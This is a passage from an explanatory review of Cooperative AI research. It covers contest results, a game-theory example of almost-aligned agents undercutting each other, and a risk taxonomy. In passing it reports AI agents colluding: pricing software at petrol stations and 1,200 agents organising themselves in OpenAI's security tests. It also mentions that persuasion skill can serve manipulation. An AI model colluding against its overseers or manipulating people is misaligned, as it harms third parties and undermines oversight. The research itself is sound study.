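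The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did clearly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. The average is hard to interpret alone because the highest possible score need not come from cooperation. If one player's payoff in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma were put on this scale, mutual cooperation would score 0.75 and mutual defection 0.25.

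Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents stood out from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The persuasion result is slightly uncomfortable, because AI also outdid champion debaters at persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A contest that rewards persuasion encourages developers to improve a skill that is just as useful for manipulation.

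Several teams reported much higher scores in practice than in the final tests, so they may have tailored their agents to the practice scenarios. The model sometimes failed to produce relevant answers and is far weaker than those of 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well today's models would do. They also do not test Shah's suggestion, because nobody could fine-tune the model. Whether agents can learn cooperative skills in such a setting, which was part of the original request in the agenda, remains open.

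### Agents that are almost aligned

Other researchers worked on theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, argue that game theory is the most natural basis for the field but needs new work to cover advanced AI. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time and automated traders played a major part.

In their main example, two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the lower of the two is the quality of the whole service. Users care only about this overall quality. The agents care about it too, but the one that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they choose the same quality.

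If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 9 instead of 6. They keep undercutting each other until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect common learning methods to end up there as well.

A bonus of 4 can make agents undercut each other even on a scale much longer than 7. With qualities from 0 to 1,000, two agents at the same level k get k + 2 each, and an agent that drops one level gets (k − 1) + 4 = k + 3. Undercutting still gains a point every time, so the agents still end at 0, although the bonus is tiny compared with the quality at stake. With a bonus below 2, undercutting by one level would lose points, and both agents could stay at the top. A small flaw in alignment can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending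 on a detail that a developer might easily overlook.

This strengthens the agenda's case that alignment and cooperation are separate problems. The farmers' agents had owners who wanted different things, but here both agents' goals almost exactly match those of the same people. It also partly answers Christiano's expectation that reasonably aligned systems would coordinate much as people do. The answer is incomplete because people can face the same game, and contracts or repeated dealings could help machines as they help people.

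Conitzer and Oesterheld then describe ways to achieve cooperation, starting with those people already use, such as repeated interaction, and moving to those better suited to software, such as reading each other's code. One relies on programs often meeting copies of themselves. Suppose an agent in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma thinks there is a probability p that the other agent will make the same choice. Its expected payoff is 1.5p − 0.5 if it cooperates and 1.5 − 1.5p if it defects, so cooperating looks better when p is above two thirds.

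Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning because it judges a choice by what one would expect after learning that one had made it. Causal decision theory rejects it, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and recommends defecting. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969 without settling it. Conitzer and Oesterheld want to know which theory a learning system will follow in practice and how to build a system that cooperates with near-copies. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested three years later reasoned evidentially.

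Conitzer runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on this programme, and in a talk he called the failures it studies "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" (Conitzer 2023). The programme is narrower than the agenda and easier to make precise. It is less useful for studying norms, language or the legitimacy of institutions, where the hard part is often working out what game people are playing.

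### From joint gains to risks

Hammond and colleagues changed the emphasis further with *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Three of the agenda's eight authors, Hughes, Leibo and Larson, were among its many contributors, along with Clifton, Conitzer, Oesterheld and Hadfield. The agenda began with the gains that agents could make together. The new report starts with what can go wrong, and sorts the failures into three kinds:

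| Failure | What happens | An example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | The first teams of agents on the Fermat project |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to reach a better outcome | The two farmers' pumping agents |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate in a way that harms others | Pricing software at German petrol stations |

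The petrol stations are one of the report's case studies. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make failures more likely: unequal information, effects that spread through networks, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, lack of commitment and trust, weak security, and "emergent agency", in which a group of agents behaves like an agent with goals or abilities that no member has.

Collusion gains the most prominence in the new arrangement. Dafoe and colleagues discussed it near the end of their paper, as a downside of cooperation, which they treated as generally good. The new arrangement gives it the same rank as the failure to cooperate, and more cooperation is no longer a safe aim without asking who else it affects. However, the categories depend on the point of view. The 1,200 agents that organised themselves in OpenAI's security tests were colluding from the company's point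 of view, although from their own they had solved a coordination problem.

### Is the field too broad?

Dafoe and colleagues foresaw this objection, warning that without a technically precise scope the name could acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning" and come to include related ideas such as aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. Yet their section on scope is looser than their definition. It includes AI research that can help solve problems of cooperation, and almost any advance in speech recognition or translation might qualify.

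Jun Shern, an early and enthusiastic reader, welcomed the name "Cooperative AI" because it brought multi-agent learning, value alignment, safety, human preferences and social good "under one umbrella", though Dafoe and colleagues had wanted more than an umbrella term. Few readers could have guessed from their titles that the papers accepted at the 2020 workshop belonged to one field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's page on the workshop lists papers on bidding in bridge, voting in the Israeli parliament, and how a machine infers rewards from a person who behaves irrationally.

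The phrase "joint welfare" is also ambiguous. A Pareto improvement is well defined, but there are usually several, and they favour different people. In the bargaining example with plans X and Y, two reasonable rules led to different plans although nobody disputed the facts. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless say that the problem is relatively well defined once the situation and the agents are given.

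Dafoe and colleagues respond to such complaints, and to the objection that multi-agent researchers were already studying this field, by describing cooperative AI as a bet that it will lead to useful conversations. This explains why its boundaries are loose but doesn't help someone decide whether a given project belongs.

Later researchers mostly dealt with the problem by using narrower definitions. Smith and colleagues consider only situations where an agent does well only by finding and achieving mutual gains. This avoids comparing one party's welfare with another's, but the organisers must decide in advance which behaviour counts as cooperative. Conitzer and Oesterheld keep to game theory and add in a footnote that people do not always want AI agents to cooperate, for instance when firms should be competing on price. They treat cooperation as something to explain and sometimes to prevent,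 although the field's name suggests it is something to promote.

A citation count would be a poor measure of the agenda's influence, because these works all cite it but only the contest by Smith and colleagues depends much on what it proposed. Smith and colleagues cite it for the principle that a test of cooperative intelligence needs varied partners, incentives and social roles, and they built their contest on that principle. Leibo and colleagues cite it when they suggest extra measurements that they do not use for their main score. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite it, along with the agendas by Clifton and by Critch and Krueger, as a reason to want cooperative AI, then set out their own programme.
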